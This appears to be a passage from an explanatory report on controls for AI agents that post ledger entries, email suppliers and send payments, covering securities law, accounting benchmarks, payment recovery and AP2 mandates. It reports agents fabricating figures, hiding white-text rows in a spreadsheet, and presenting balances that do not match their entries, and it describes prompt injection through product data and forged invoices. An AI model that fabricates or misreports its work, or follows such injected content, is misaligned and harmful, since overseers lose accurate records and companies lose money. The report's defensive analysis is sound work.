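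Once the company has published accounts containing the error, it also has to decide whether the error is material, meaning important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. An error of $44,000 is 0.4% of an annual profit of $10 million but 9% of a profit of $500,000. Even a small error can be material, for example if it turns a profit into a loss. The company can usually correct an immaterial error in its current accounts. If the error is material, it must restate the old accounts and warn investors not to rely on them. The agent's tool and the entry are the same as in January, but the company can no longer fully undo the mistake. Investors may already have traded shares based on the wrong figures, and a correcting entry can't reverse those trades.

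### Which companies the law binds

Section 13(b)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act applies to companies that have securities registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file reports with it, including companies listed on US exchanges. According to the SEC's *Recordkeeping and Internal Controls Provisions*, the section requires them to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately, fairly and "in reasonable detail".

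Companies covered by Section 13(b) must also have internal accounting controls. According to Global Relay's *SEC Rule 13(b)*, these controls must give reasonable assurance that management authorises transactions and that the company records them well enough to prepare its financial statements. The section also limits access to the company's assets to what management has authorised. A credential that lets an agent do more than management intended may therefore be a legal problem as well as a security one.

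SEC Actions, a law blog, points out that the duty to keep accurate books has no exception for immaterial or unintended errors, so the insurance entry could matter legally even if no investor would care about $44,000. But the word "reasonable" leaves room for honest mistakes, and the Act defines it as what would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. One wrong entry in a well-run system is unlikely to be a violation. The company would find it harder to defend an agent that had expensed every annual invoice for a year without anyone noticing.

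Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a company's annual report must also state that management is responsible for its controls over financial reporting and assess how effective they were at the end of the year (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*). An outside auditor must check that assessment, except at smaller listed companies and "emerging growth companies", a category for recently listed ones, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law as of April 2026. Smaller companies must still keep accurate books. When the SEC gave some of them more time to comply with section 404, it stressed that section 13(b)(2) continued to apply.

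Under Section 404, management may have to report a "material weakness" in the company's controls even if every entry an agent posted was correct. Controls have a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that they will fail to prevent or catch a material error in time. This could be the case if an agent can post any amount without review and no later check would catch a large error. The expected-loss formula used earlier leaves out this consequence, because it gives zero for an agent that makes no mistakes.

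SEC Rule 17a-4 applies to a narrower group, mainly broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires them to keep their main ledgers for six years, and bank statements, bills payable and business communications for three. An accounts-payable agent at a broker-dealer would handle all of these records, and its emails to suppliers would count as business communications.

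Germany applies a similar idea much more widely, because its Commercial Code binds merchants in general, including every limited company, listed or not. Section 239 forbids changing an entry in a way that makes its original content impossible to establish, or that leaves it unclear whether the change dates from the original entry or later. An unlisted German packaging company must therefore make sure its agent cannot simply overwrite the ledger.

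### Correcting a ledger without deleting anything

Suppose the clerk deletes the agent's insurance entry and posts the correct one. The balances are now right, but a report that a manager printed the day before shows a $48,000 expense that no longer matches anything in the ledger, and an auditor can't see that the agent makes this kind of mistake. If deletion were normal practice, a thief could also post a false invoice, collect the money and remove the entry. A correcting entry leaves the original in place, so the ledger still shows what the company had recorded on each date, when the record was corrected and who corrected it.

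Broker-dealers have two ways to preserve electronic records under Rule 17a-4. Until 2023, they had to store the records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) describes the second option, an audit trail, which the SEC added that year. The system may allow changes, but it must record every modification and deletion with its date and time and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible. It must also be able to recreate the original record. The SEC expected this option to let many firms use their ordinary business systems.

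The choice between unalterable storage and an audit trail affects how much a firm depends on limiting what the agent's login can do. An agent can't overwrite a record in unalterable storage, whichever login it uses. With an audit trail, it may be able to change the record, and the firm then relies on the trail to recover the original, so the agent's login must have no power over the trail. The rule calls for the identity of an individual and doesn't mention software agents. If the agent works through a bookkeeper's login, the trail will attribute changes to her that she never saw. The record would be more accurate if the agent had its own login and the trail also included the name of whoever approved each entry.

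Neither method checks whether an entry is correct, so both would preserve the agent's insurance mistake. If the agent loses its connection while correcting the mistake and posts the correcting entry twice, January's insurance expense becomes minus $40,000. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime designed to prevent such conflicts. It blocks a tool call identical to an earlier one, and it runs write tools one at a time, though it can run several read tools at once. A repeated correction would still get past the block if the agent changed one word of the description.

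### How well agents keep books

In 2025, the research company Penrose tested whether language models could close the books of a real software company month after month. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, used one year of the company's data and compared the models' balances with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

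The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, and then struggled to correct their mistakes. Each month starts from the previous month's balances, so an error in a balance can remain until someone corrects it. The insurance error is a mild case because it shrinks by $4,000 a month. If the agent records the same customer payment twice, the error does not shrink over time, and a later attempt to reconcile the accounts may add another.

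Newer models are better but still unreliable on the hardest tests. Benchek and colleagues gave nine models 160 accounting tasks, such as posting entries, reconciling accounts and calculating accruals, set in ten invented companies. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria, 56.4%. Each model tried every task eight times. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gave at least one fully correct answer on 21.5% of tasks, the highest share of any model. No model was fully correct on all eight attempts for more than 2.6% of tasks.

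These scores probably understate how agents would do on everyday work. Benchek and colleagues chose companies whose tasks earlier models had found difficult, and planted contradictions in the documents. The test uses a snapshot of each company at the end of one month, so it can't show whether errors still grow as they did in Penrose's test. The agents also couldn't ask a colleague when the evidence was unclear, as a human accountant would.

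For permissions, the type of mistake a model makes matters more than its exact score. Benchek and colleagues analysed 74 poor attempts by the three best models and found that most of the failures were errors of reasoning and none were errors in using the tools. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A runtime that checked only the format of the entry would have accepted it.

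*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, found the same pattern. The most accurate agent solved 59% of the harder tasks. Among agents built on Claude and GPT models, misreading or poor professional judgment caused 85% of the erroneous attempts, and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For agents built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen, the shares were 52% and 47%. Some agents misread a bi-weekly pay schedule and counted each month's salary twice.

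Agents also make up figures. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents' notes on who had paid for what in a conversation. The agents most often omitted transactions, but they also duplicated some and invented others. One agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, recorded a payment for a sandwich that nobody had mentioned. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found unsupported or fabricated values among otherwise valid results, which makes them hard to spot. One agent in that test built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a standard spreadsheet function.

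Companies that sell accounting software report better results on narrower tasks. In DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, Grok 4.5 scored 84.2%, the highest of 42 models. The same model met only 40.8% of the criteria in the test by Benchek and colleagues, so scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* compares models with outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions, but it tests only classification, which means choosing the right account for each transaction. Digits also sells a product that competed in the test.

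Public Accountant cites a study by researchers at Stanford and MIT in which accountants using AI bookkeeping tools closed the month 7.5 days sooner, with no loss of quality. This supports letting agents prepare entries while accountants stay involved, but doesn't show that agents could safely post them alone.

### When the preparer is an agent

Companies have long had one person prepare an entry and another approve it. A false entry then gets through only if both make a mistake or they collude. If the agent is the preparer, the separation could work like this:

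1. The agent drafts the entry and attaches the invoice. Its login can save drafts but can't post them.
2. The accounting software checks that the debits equal the credits, the accounts exist and the month is open.
3. A person compares the draft with the invoice. Her login can approve or reject the draft but can't edit it.
4. The software posts exactly what she approved. If anyone has changed the draft since, it needs a new approval.
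5. The ledger records the agent as preparer and the person as approver.

The approver also needs the right information. If her screen shows only "Insurance expense, $48,000", she may well approve the draft because the amount matches the invoice. She can catch the mistake only if the screen also shows that the policy lasts a year.

An agent's summary is a poor substitute for the entries themselves. *FinBalance* (2026) tests models by replaying their journal entries through a ledger. PulseAugur's summary of the results, *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation*, reports significant gaps between the balance sheets that models presented and those that their entries produced. An approver who read only the agent's balance sheet might therefore approve figures that don't match the ledger.

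The separation can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. An agent that works in the approver's browser may be able to press her approval button. An approver with 300 drafts to review may stop opening the invoices, or ask the agent whether its drafts are correct. Some companies also want fewer people involved. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent that prepares journal entries, and promises 70% faster "zero-touch" processing. *How GenAI can save you time during the accounting cycle*, from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, recommends AI for similar work but quotes an accountant who expects that closing a period will always need professional oversight.

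### A second agent as the approver

A company might save the approver's time by having a second agent review the first one's drafts. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistake:

errors left = N × p × (s + (1 − s) × m)

Suppose one agent writes 1,000 entries and gets 5% of them wrong, and a second agent checks them. The second agent approves an incorrect entry whenever it shares the first agent's mistake, and it misses 5% of the other errors by chance. If the agents never share a mistake, two or three of the 50 errors remain. If the second agent shares 60% of the first agent's mistakes, 31 remain. These figures are invented, but they show that the second agent's own accuracy can matter less than its similarity to the first.

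Two agents on the same model have learned from the same data and will read the same invoice, so a prompt injection in the invoice that fools one may fool the other. Running one of them on a different model doesn't remove the problem. On one task in the test by Benchek and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted the same incorrect cost variance because they had taken it from the same source.

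However, the gap between 21.5% and 2.6% suggests that many of a model's errors do not recur every time it attempts the same task. A second agent on that model could catch some of these, particularly if it prepared its own entry without seeing the first and the software compared the two. Checking an entry may also be easier than preparing one, although the tests mainly measured how well agents complete their own tasks.

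Benchek and colleagues asked models to review a law firm's client costs. Someone had wrongly treated $23,500 of lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an asset, much as the agent did with the insurance. Muse Spark 1.1 found that the asset account and the supporting records both showed zero, and wrongly concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. It had retrieved the relevant bills but hadn't opened the document that explained how to treat them.

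A second agent on the same model is therefore useful for finding mistakes but shouldn't count as an independent approver. Separating preparer from approver is also meant to stop deliberate fraud, and a developer who can change both agents' instructions controls both roles. For the insurance invoice, a simple software rule that sends every invoice covering more than one month to a person would be more dependable, provided the dates are read correctly.

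### What FINRA tells broker-dealers

FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees US broker-dealers, warns in its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) that agents may act without human validation and approval, and may exceed the scope and authority the user intended. It adds that outcomes can be hard to trace or explain when an agent reasons through many steps. Its other concerns include agents' misuse of sensitive data and lack of specialist knowledge.

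The insurance entry illustrates both the authority and the tracing problem. An agent allowed to enter new invoices may not be authorized to correct a closed month, but the same credential may let it do both. If the agent makes the correction, the ledger will show the accounts and amounts but not why the agent chose them. An examiner would also need the invoice, the record of tool calls and the name of the approver.

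FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it does. The report states that it creates no new legal or regulatory requirements and that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. A broker-dealer that ignored the suggestions could still break existing rules on supervision and record-keeping. FINRA also found that firms' most common use of generative AI is still reading documents to summarise them and extract information.

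### Whether financial records are a separate class

The law gives some reason to treat financial records as a separate class. A company may have to answer for an entry that lost it no money, keep evidence of its mistakes for years, and report weak controls even if they have not caused an error. A company that asks the four questions about a write, such as who relies on it and whether anyone can undo it, will identify these duties only if it takes the last question, about the law, seriously.

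Whether a record is regulated is a poor guide to how much harm an error in it can do. Suppose a holiday camp has an agent update a spreadsheet of children's allergies that no law covers. The agent merges the entries for two children with the same surname and deletes a peanut allergy. The camp's accounts come under more rules, but the worst mistake in them might cost some thousands of dollars, while the deleted allergy could kill a child. An agent could do similar harm by deleting a factory's informal note that a machine's safety guard is missing.

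Regulation can make a mistake less dangerous by adding checks. Each ledger entry has to balance, staff compare the accounts with bank statements, and an auditor may examine them at the end of the year. The allergy list, by contrast, might not be checked until lunch. If a company applied its strictest controls only to regulated records, the agent would still be free to edit the list.

It makes more sense to base a record's retention on the law and its protection on the possible harm. A $12 parking receipt at a broker-dealer must be kept for the legally required period but hardly needs a senior approver. The allergy list has no legal retention period in this example, but a person should confirm every deletion before it takes effect.

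## What changes when a write reaches an outside party

A mistake in the ledger usually stays inside the company until the company publishes its accounts. An email or a payment reaches someone else at once. Suppose the packaging supplier asks whether the company wants its usual 1,000 boxes, and the agent replies through `email_supplier` that it wants 10,000. The company can't delete the message from the supplier's mailbox. By the time a clerk notices, the supplier may have bought the cardboard and started cutting it. The company can then cancel the order only if the supplier agrees or the law allows it.

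If the agent had entered 10,000 boxes in the company's own stock system, the clerk could have corrected the same error alone.

### When an agent's message binds the company

In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, settles part of the dispute over the boxes. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act covers "electronic agents", programs that act for someone without a person reviewing each step. Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*), a program can form a contract with a person, or with another program even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. The company therefore can't escape the order merely because no employee saw the email. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, has a similar rule for programs whose actions are legally attributable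 to the company.

The 1999 Act treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it. Its drafters were thinking of simple software, such as a carmaker's computer that reorders parts within set limits. In their official comments, they also anticipated programs that act autonomously, and left it to the courts to fit these into the Act's definition. Ordinary contract law still decides whether there is a contract and what its terms are, so a vague email about boxes might not amount to an order.

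The Act gives less protection to a company whose program makes a mistake than to a person who makes one while dealing with a program. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website may be able to withdraw if the site gave her no chance to correct the number and she reports the error promptly. A company whose agent orders too many boxes generally has to rely on the law of mistake, which may help if the supplier knew or should have known the order was wrong.

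The company and the supplier can agree in advance on a procedure for catching errors, such as confirming unusually large orders by phone. If the company follows it but the supplier doesn't, the company may avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught.

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a mistake of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the court held that it had no right to. Because the program could only follow its instructions, the judges looked at what its programmer had known and believed. This test is hard to apply to a language model, whose developer didn't choose its answers in advance.

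A message can also make a company liable without forming a contract. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline later refused a partial refund.

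*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 for the difference in fares.

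The decision is a modest precedent. It doesn't hold that a chatbot can make a contract, and Air Canada neither explained how the chatbot worked nor produced the contract terms it relied on. In a mailing-list post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt was also a consumer, whereas a supplier that knows it is dealing with an AI agent may find it harder to show that its reliance was reasonable, especially if each email includes a request to confirm orders with a person.

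More recent law also makes it difficult to blame the agent. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The UN's 2024 model law on automated contracting offers companies more protection, but only in countries that enact it. Under one optional provision, the supplier couldn't rely on an order if it knew or should have known that the company could not reasonably have expected its system to place that order.

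### Getting a payment back

How easily the company can recover a payment depends on how it paid. The table summarises the card networks' dispute rules, US credit card law, the EU's Payment Services Directive and Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers business transfers in the US.

| Method | Getting the money back | Who bears the loss if a thief makes the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card in the US | The company can dispute the charge, usually within about four months, for instance if the goods never came or the seller charged twice | The card issuer, above $50, but a business with ten or more employee cards can agree to other terms |
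| Bank transfer in the EU | The company generally can't revoke an order that its bank has received. If it gave the wrong account number, its bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money | Usually the bank, unless the company was grossly negligent, but businesses can agree to less protection |
| Business bank transfer in the US | Once the recipient's bank has accepted the transfer, cancellation is possible only in a few cases, such as a duplicate or a wrong payee, and normally needs that bank's agreement | Usually the company, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure |
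| Cryptocurrency | On most networks, only the recipient can return a confirmed transfer | Usually the company |

The protection against theft probably won't cover a mistake by the company's own agent. US card law treats a use as unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A company that gives its agent a card has probably given it authority, even if it regrets the payment. A bank will also normally treat a payment made with the company's credential as the company's own.

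It is less clear who bears the loss when a forged invoice tricks the agent into paying a thief, because lawmakers wrote these rules before such agents existed. A prudent company would assume that it will bear the loss and have to claim the money back from the recipient. An honest supplier paid by mistake will probably return the money or deduct it from the next invoice, but a thief will have moved it elsewhere.

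Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch before a transfer. This check could catch a forged invoice that gives the packaging supplier's name and a thief's account number. But it only helps if the runtime stops the payment when it receives a warning, and businesses that send payments in batches can opt out of the check.

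### More tools that can pay

The number of public payment tools has grown quickly, but seems to have grown roughly in line with agent tools in general. In a study of public agent tools, Stein counted 47 Model Context Protocol servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, about 34 times as many. The total number of public tools in the study grew 36-fold over the same period, although comparing servers with tools is imprecise.

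Stein found a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency. This concerns financial regulators because such payments are harder to reverse and less closely supervised. However, Stein counted only the tools developers have published, not the payments agents make.

The count of 1,578 servers may also include some that can't send money. The paper's text describes the counted servers as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with any payment tools. Stein had a language model rate each server's payment autonomy, from showing payment information, through creating a payment link, to sending the money. Six people agreed with the model's classification 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, which is only moderate agreement.

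In another way, the number is too low. The rating instructions gave a tool that controls a whole computer as an example of a tool with no payment function. But if such a tool is logged in to the company's bank, an agent can use it to pay anyone.

### One invoice, two payments

Suppose the agent is paying the packaging supplier's invoice for 4,800 euros, and the connection fails at a bad moment:

1. The runtime sends the instruction, and the bank pays the supplier.
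2. The line drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. After 30 seconds, the runtime tells the model that `send_payment` has timed out.
3. The model takes this to mean that the payment failed and calls `send_payment` again.
4. The bank receives a second valid instruction and pays another 4,800 euros.
5. The agent posts one entry to close the debt. The ledger shows 4,800 euros leaving the bank, but the bank statement shows 9,600.

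Payment services use a unique key, called an idempotency key, to prevent a repeated request from making a second payment. The key for the first instalment of invoice 2071 might be `INV-2071-1`. The bank stores the key with the result of the payment and returns that result if the same key arrives again, so the agent gets the confirmation it missed.

This works only if the retry carries the same key. If the runtime generates a new random key for every tool call, the bank will treat the retry as a second payment. A key based on the invoice also prevents a duplicate payment if a run stops partway and another run finds the invoice still marked unpaid, as long as the bank still has the key. Some payment services discard keys after a day, so the runtime should also check for an existing payment before it pays an old invoice.

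Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the company's 10,000 payments a year time out, and that in half of those cases the bank has already paid. An agent that retries every time will make 25 duplicate payments, worth 120,000 euros if each is for 4,800. Forbidding retries isn't enough, because it will leave the other 25 suppliers unpaid. With a reliable idempotency key, the agent can retry all 50 and pay each supplier once.

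The key prevents duplicate payments, but it doesn't protect the company from a payment to the wrong account. If the first instruction names a thief's account, the bank will pay the thief. The key can also get in the way of the correction. When the clerk tries to pay the real supplier under `INV-2071-1`, the bank may return the old result or reject the instruction because its details have changed. She then needs a new key, and the runtime should let only a person create one for an invoice that the company has already paid.

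If the key also included the account number, an agent's retry with a different account number would have a new key, and the bank could pay both accounts.

### Recipient lists, spending caps and delayed sending

A recipient list limits where the agent can send messages and money. The safest kind lets the model choose a supplier but not enter an address or account number. For example, the model calls `send_payment` for supplier 311, and the runtime fills in the account the company has on file. A forged invoice can't change that account unless someone uses it to get the list changed. The agent should therefore not be able to edit the list, and a clerk should confirm new bank details by calling a number the company already had.

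The list must cover every tool that reaches outsiders, including calendar invitations like the one in Owiredu-Ashley's test. Even with a complete list, the agent can still choose the wrong listed recipient, for example by paying supplier 113 instead of 311 or sending one supplier's prices to another. To prevent the first mistake, the runtime can require an open invoice from the supplier it is about to pay. The second is harder to prevent, because the runtime would have to check the message text. For routine messages, the company could use fixed templates that let the agent fill in only an invoice number and a date.

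Spending caps limit the loss when a fraudulent payment gets past other checks. A cap on each payment is easy to evade, since an attacker who wants 48,000 euros can send ten invoices for 4,800 each. The company also needs a cap on the total paid to each supplier, perhaps equal to the value of that supplier's open purchase orders, and another on everything the agent pays in a day. Anyone who gets hold of the bank credential can bypass caps enforced by the runtime by contacting the bank directly, but limits set at the bank would still apply.

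With delayed sending, a message or payment waits in the company's system before it goes out. While it waits, the clerk can delete it without anyone's consent, just as she could correct a ledger entry. The delay has little value if nobody checks the queue, so the runtime should flag new accounts, unusual amounts and repeated invoice numbers for her. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay, because someone forging an invoice would surely mark it urgent.

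### Signed payment mandates

A recipient list and a cap in the company's runtime give a merchant or a bank no evidence of what someone allowed the agent to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to provide that evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. Only the holder of a private key can produce its signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

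The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes one mode in which the user approves each purchase and another in which she sets limits and leaves. In the second mode, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one with limits on what it may buy and one with limits on the payment.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model controls, shows the limits to the user for her approval. The signed mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
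3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
4. The agent creates two "closed" mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, so they fail verification if anyone presents them for a different one.
5. The agent shows the payment mandates to the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment. The provider checks the signatures and the limits, then issues a credential for this purchase.
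6. The merchant makes the same kind of check on the checkout mandates, and its payment processor takes the money.
7. The agent receives signed receipts for the checkout and the payment.

If the user stays, she sees the final basket and price and approves the closed mandates herself. In both modes, deterministic software must do the checking, because the specification treats any language model in the process as a possible attacker.

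AP2 also has a rule that would help prevent the double payment. An agent that has presented an open mandate may not present another until it receives a signed rejection of the first. A timeout doesn't count as a rejection, so the agent has to find out what happened before trying again.

AP2 is still changing. Google published the first version in 2025. In April 2026, it added support for purchases made without the user present and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the transfer as a way to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. The FIDO Alliance describes the contributions from Google and Mastercard as an initial foundation for its own specifications. Its payments group will review and develop them further, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance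 wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

Merchants may have to support several systems. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Card payments don't yet routinely carry information about what a customer authorised an agent to do, but EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a framework to provide it (PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2 October 2026).

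Security tests have found a weakness that signatures don't remove. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested prompt injection on a shopping system built to the AP2 specification, with the user present. It explains that mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that led to it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this work and reports that malicious content could change how the agent ranked products and make it leak the user's data.

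Aviv and colleagues then analysed version 0.2. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one of five ways of setting up the system. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. If an attacker can alter the product data, tool results or messages that the agent uses to prepare a purchase, the agent may prepare a bad purchase that passes every check, without any forged signature. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed against a shop or bank with its own fraud controls.

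The tighter a mandate's limits, the better it protects the user. An attacker can do much less with "Packaging from supplier 311, up to 5,000 euros" than with "office purchases up to 50,000 euros". The agent drafts these limits, so if an attacker has already influenced it, the last chance to notice may be when the user reads them on the trusted screen.

AP2 also doesn't fit the packaging supplier's invoice very well, because it assumes the merchant signs each checkout, and this supplier emails a document. The company could still borrow the idea by having the clerk check the invoice, then sign its number, the amount and the supplier's account. Software outside the agent's control would release only a payment that matched all three. Her signature would prevent the agent from changing the account afterwards, but it wouldn't help if she had approved a forged invoice.

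### What the limits cost

One objection to these controls is that an agent saves little work if it has to wait for a person. One model tested by Wang and colleagues completed a smaller share of its tasks when it needed approval, which gives the objection some support. But a survey cited by Stein found that 68% of those deploying agents restrict them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. These organisations evidently still find agents worth using, although the survey doesn't show how much more the agents could do unrestricted.

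Neither result measures the cost of delaying payments or limiting recipients, and published evidence on that seems scarce. In the invented example used earlier, holding each payment for a day reduced the expected loss from $175,000 a year to $25,000. As a rough estimate, a clerk who spent two minutes checking each of the 10,000 payments would work about 333 hours. At $40 an hour, that would cost about $13,300, far less than the $150,000 saved. The clerk could avoid most of those hours by checking only new accounts and large amounts, but would then catch fewer errors.

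The agent would still do the slower parts of the job, such as reading invoices, matching them to orders and preparing payments. The delay often costs nothing, because many suppliers allow 30 days to pay. It matters more when an agent is trading or buying something that may sell out, and the company could then allow immediate payment up to a small cap. A delay can occasionally cost money in accounts payable too. If the packaging supplier offers a 2% discount for payment within ten days and the agent prepares the payment on the tenth, holding it overnight loses the company the 96-euro discount.

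## How permissions are enforced, with a full permission set for one agent

A company that wants no payment above 10,000 euros can put that limit in the tool's label, the model's instructions, the model's training, the runtime, or the credential that the bank accepts. The choice affects what happens when the model gets the limit wrong, even if the wording is the same.

| Where the limit is | How it works | What can defeat it |
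|---|---|---|
| Tool annotation | A label tells the runtime what kind of tool it is, so the runtime knows when to ask a person | A wrong label |
| Instructions | The model reads the limit together with its task | A model that overlooks it, or injected text that contradicts it |
| Training | The model has learned to prefer the less powerful tool | A situation unlike those in training |
| Runtime rule | Ordinary software refuses the call | A route around the runtime, or a case the rule doesn't cover |
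| Credential | The bank or accounting system refuses the request | A stronger credential within the agent's reach |

Instructions and training make a bad tool call less likely, while a runtime rule or a credential can block one the model has already made. An annotation does neither unless other software acts on it.

### Four hints about a tool

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's developer set four true-or-false hints about the tool. `readOnlyHint` indicates whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified. `destructiveHint` indicates whether its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it. `idempotentHint` indicates whether repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect, and `openWorldHint` indicates whether the tool deals with outside parties or stays within a closed system.

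If a tool has no hints, a client (the program that connects the model to its tools) should assume by default that the tool writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. A missing hint should therefore lead only to an unnecessary approval. But according to the post on the Model Context Protocol blog, many servers ship without hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

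An honest author might label the accounts-payable tools like this:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |
| `read_ledger` | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| `append_run_log` | No | No | No | No |
| `post_journal_entry` | No | No | No | No |
| `email_supplier` | No | No | No | Yes |
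| `send_payment` | No | No | Only with an idempotency key | Yes |

The log and the ledger get the same labels, although in the invented figures used earlier a mistaken ledger entry costs 200 times as much as a mistaken log entry. Under a literal reading of the definition, a payment is non-destructive because it adds a transaction and deletes nothing, but a careful author would leave that hint at its default. Even accurate labels are therefore too coarse for a company that wants to grade writes by their consequences.

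Labels can also be false. The protocol doesn't check hints against a tool's code, so whoever runs a server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. This can also happen by accident, for example if a developer changes `read_inbox` to archive each message it fetches and forgets to update the hint. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during discussion of the original proposal how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The designers decided to call every annotation a hint and tell clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server.

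A company that runs its own server can reasonably use the hints to decide which calls need approval. It has much less reason to trust hints from a server that an employee found online, but most clients treat any installed server as trusted. The blog post recommends network controls or a sandbox wherever someone needs a guarantee.

### A cloud rule that depends on a label

Software can turn a label into a refusal. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives administrators a rule that blocks every tool not marked as read-only. In simplified form:

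deny tool calls by anyone if isReadOnly = false, where a missing mark counts as false

When an agent calls `send_payment` under this rule, the call fails with an error, regardless of the model's instructions. An administrator can apply the rule to one project, a folder of projects or a whole organisation. A second attribute identifies the application making the call, so a rule can target one agent. Administrators can use both attributes only to deny access, so a read-only mark never grants permission by itself. If a tool is wrongly marked read-only, this rule won't block it, but the agent still needs separate permission to call it.

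But the rule checks how a tool is marked, not what it does, so the protection depends on whoever vouches for the mark. Google Cloud's instructions do not explain who that is. It is presumably Google for Google's own tools, but for a tool the company built, it may be the same developer who made the mistake.

The company can have a second person check the mark against the code, and again whenever the code changes. It can also run the tool on a copy of the ledger and compare the contents before and after. The best protection is a read-only login behind the tool, because a false mark on `read_ledger` then does no harm. This login also covers a gap in the rule, which applies only to tool calls made through the protocol. An agent with a shell might send the same request directly to the accounting system.

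Like any division into reads and writes, the rule would also block the accounts-payable agent's log lines together with its payments.

### Whether models choose the less powerful tool

Many developers rely on written instructions. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public software projects and found that fewer than 1% declared any permission boundaries, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows, which are scripts that automatically test and publish code. Madatha calls the comparison only indicative because the program that searched the files was fragile. A project may also limit its agent through credentials, which wouldn't appear in these files.

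An agent that has more power than it needs may still choose not to use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested how often eleven models do so. The study used 544 simulated scenarios in fields from databases to healthcare. Each had a task and six tools, three with limited powers and three with more than the task needed. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone, so an agent never needed a more powerful one.

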